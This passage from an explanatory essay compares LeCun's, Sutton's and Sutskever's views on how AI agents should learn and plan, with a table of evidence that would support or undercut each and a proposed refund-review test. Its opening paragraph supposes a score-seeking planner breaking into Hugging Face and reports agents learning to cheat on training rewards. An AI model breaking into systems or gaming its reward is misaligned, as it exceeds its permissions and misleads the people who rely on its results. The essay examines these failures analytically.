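Neither proposal would clearly prevent conduct failures. A planner whose only goal was a high test score would also break into Hugging Face if its world model predicted that this would raise the score. LeCun's guardrails could forbid the break-in, but only if someone wrote the right rule in advance and the representation kept enough detail to show when a plan would violate it. Sutton's agents would pursue rewards in the world, and OpenAI has seen agents learn to cheat when training rewarded the attempt.

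LeCun also expects people to stay involved. He thinks AI systems will work like research assistants for a long time and that "we will still be their boss". People would still choose the tasks, but the assistants could do them unsupervised.

### Results that would count

Each position predicts something that researchers could observe.

| Position | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
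| LeCun: plan with a world model | A JEPA system that takes instructions in words and fails less often at a real job than a language-model agent with the same tools | Language-model agents that reach 99.9 percent on long, unfamiliar jobs without an outside checker |
| Sutton: learn from experience | An agent that updates its weights on the job, keeps its old skills and makes fewer errors than one with notes | An agent with fixed weights and notes that improves over months as fast as a new employee |
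| Sutskever: better generalisation first | Test scores that keep rising while success on slightly different real work does not | Equal success on kinds of work that developers never trained for |
| Reinforcement learning on language models will do | Open-ended work that improves as fast as work software can check | A gap between the two that persists or widens as training grows |

The comparison between an agent with notes and a new employee would be the cheapest to run. A shop could have a person review an agent's first 3,000 refunds, save every correction in the agent's notes, and count how often the agent repeats a corrected mistake. In the example with 50 exceptions, an agent that never repeats a mistake would finish with a failure rate of about 0.25 percent. If the agent kept repeating corrected mistakes, the shop would have evidence for Sutton's view and a reason to keep its reviewer.
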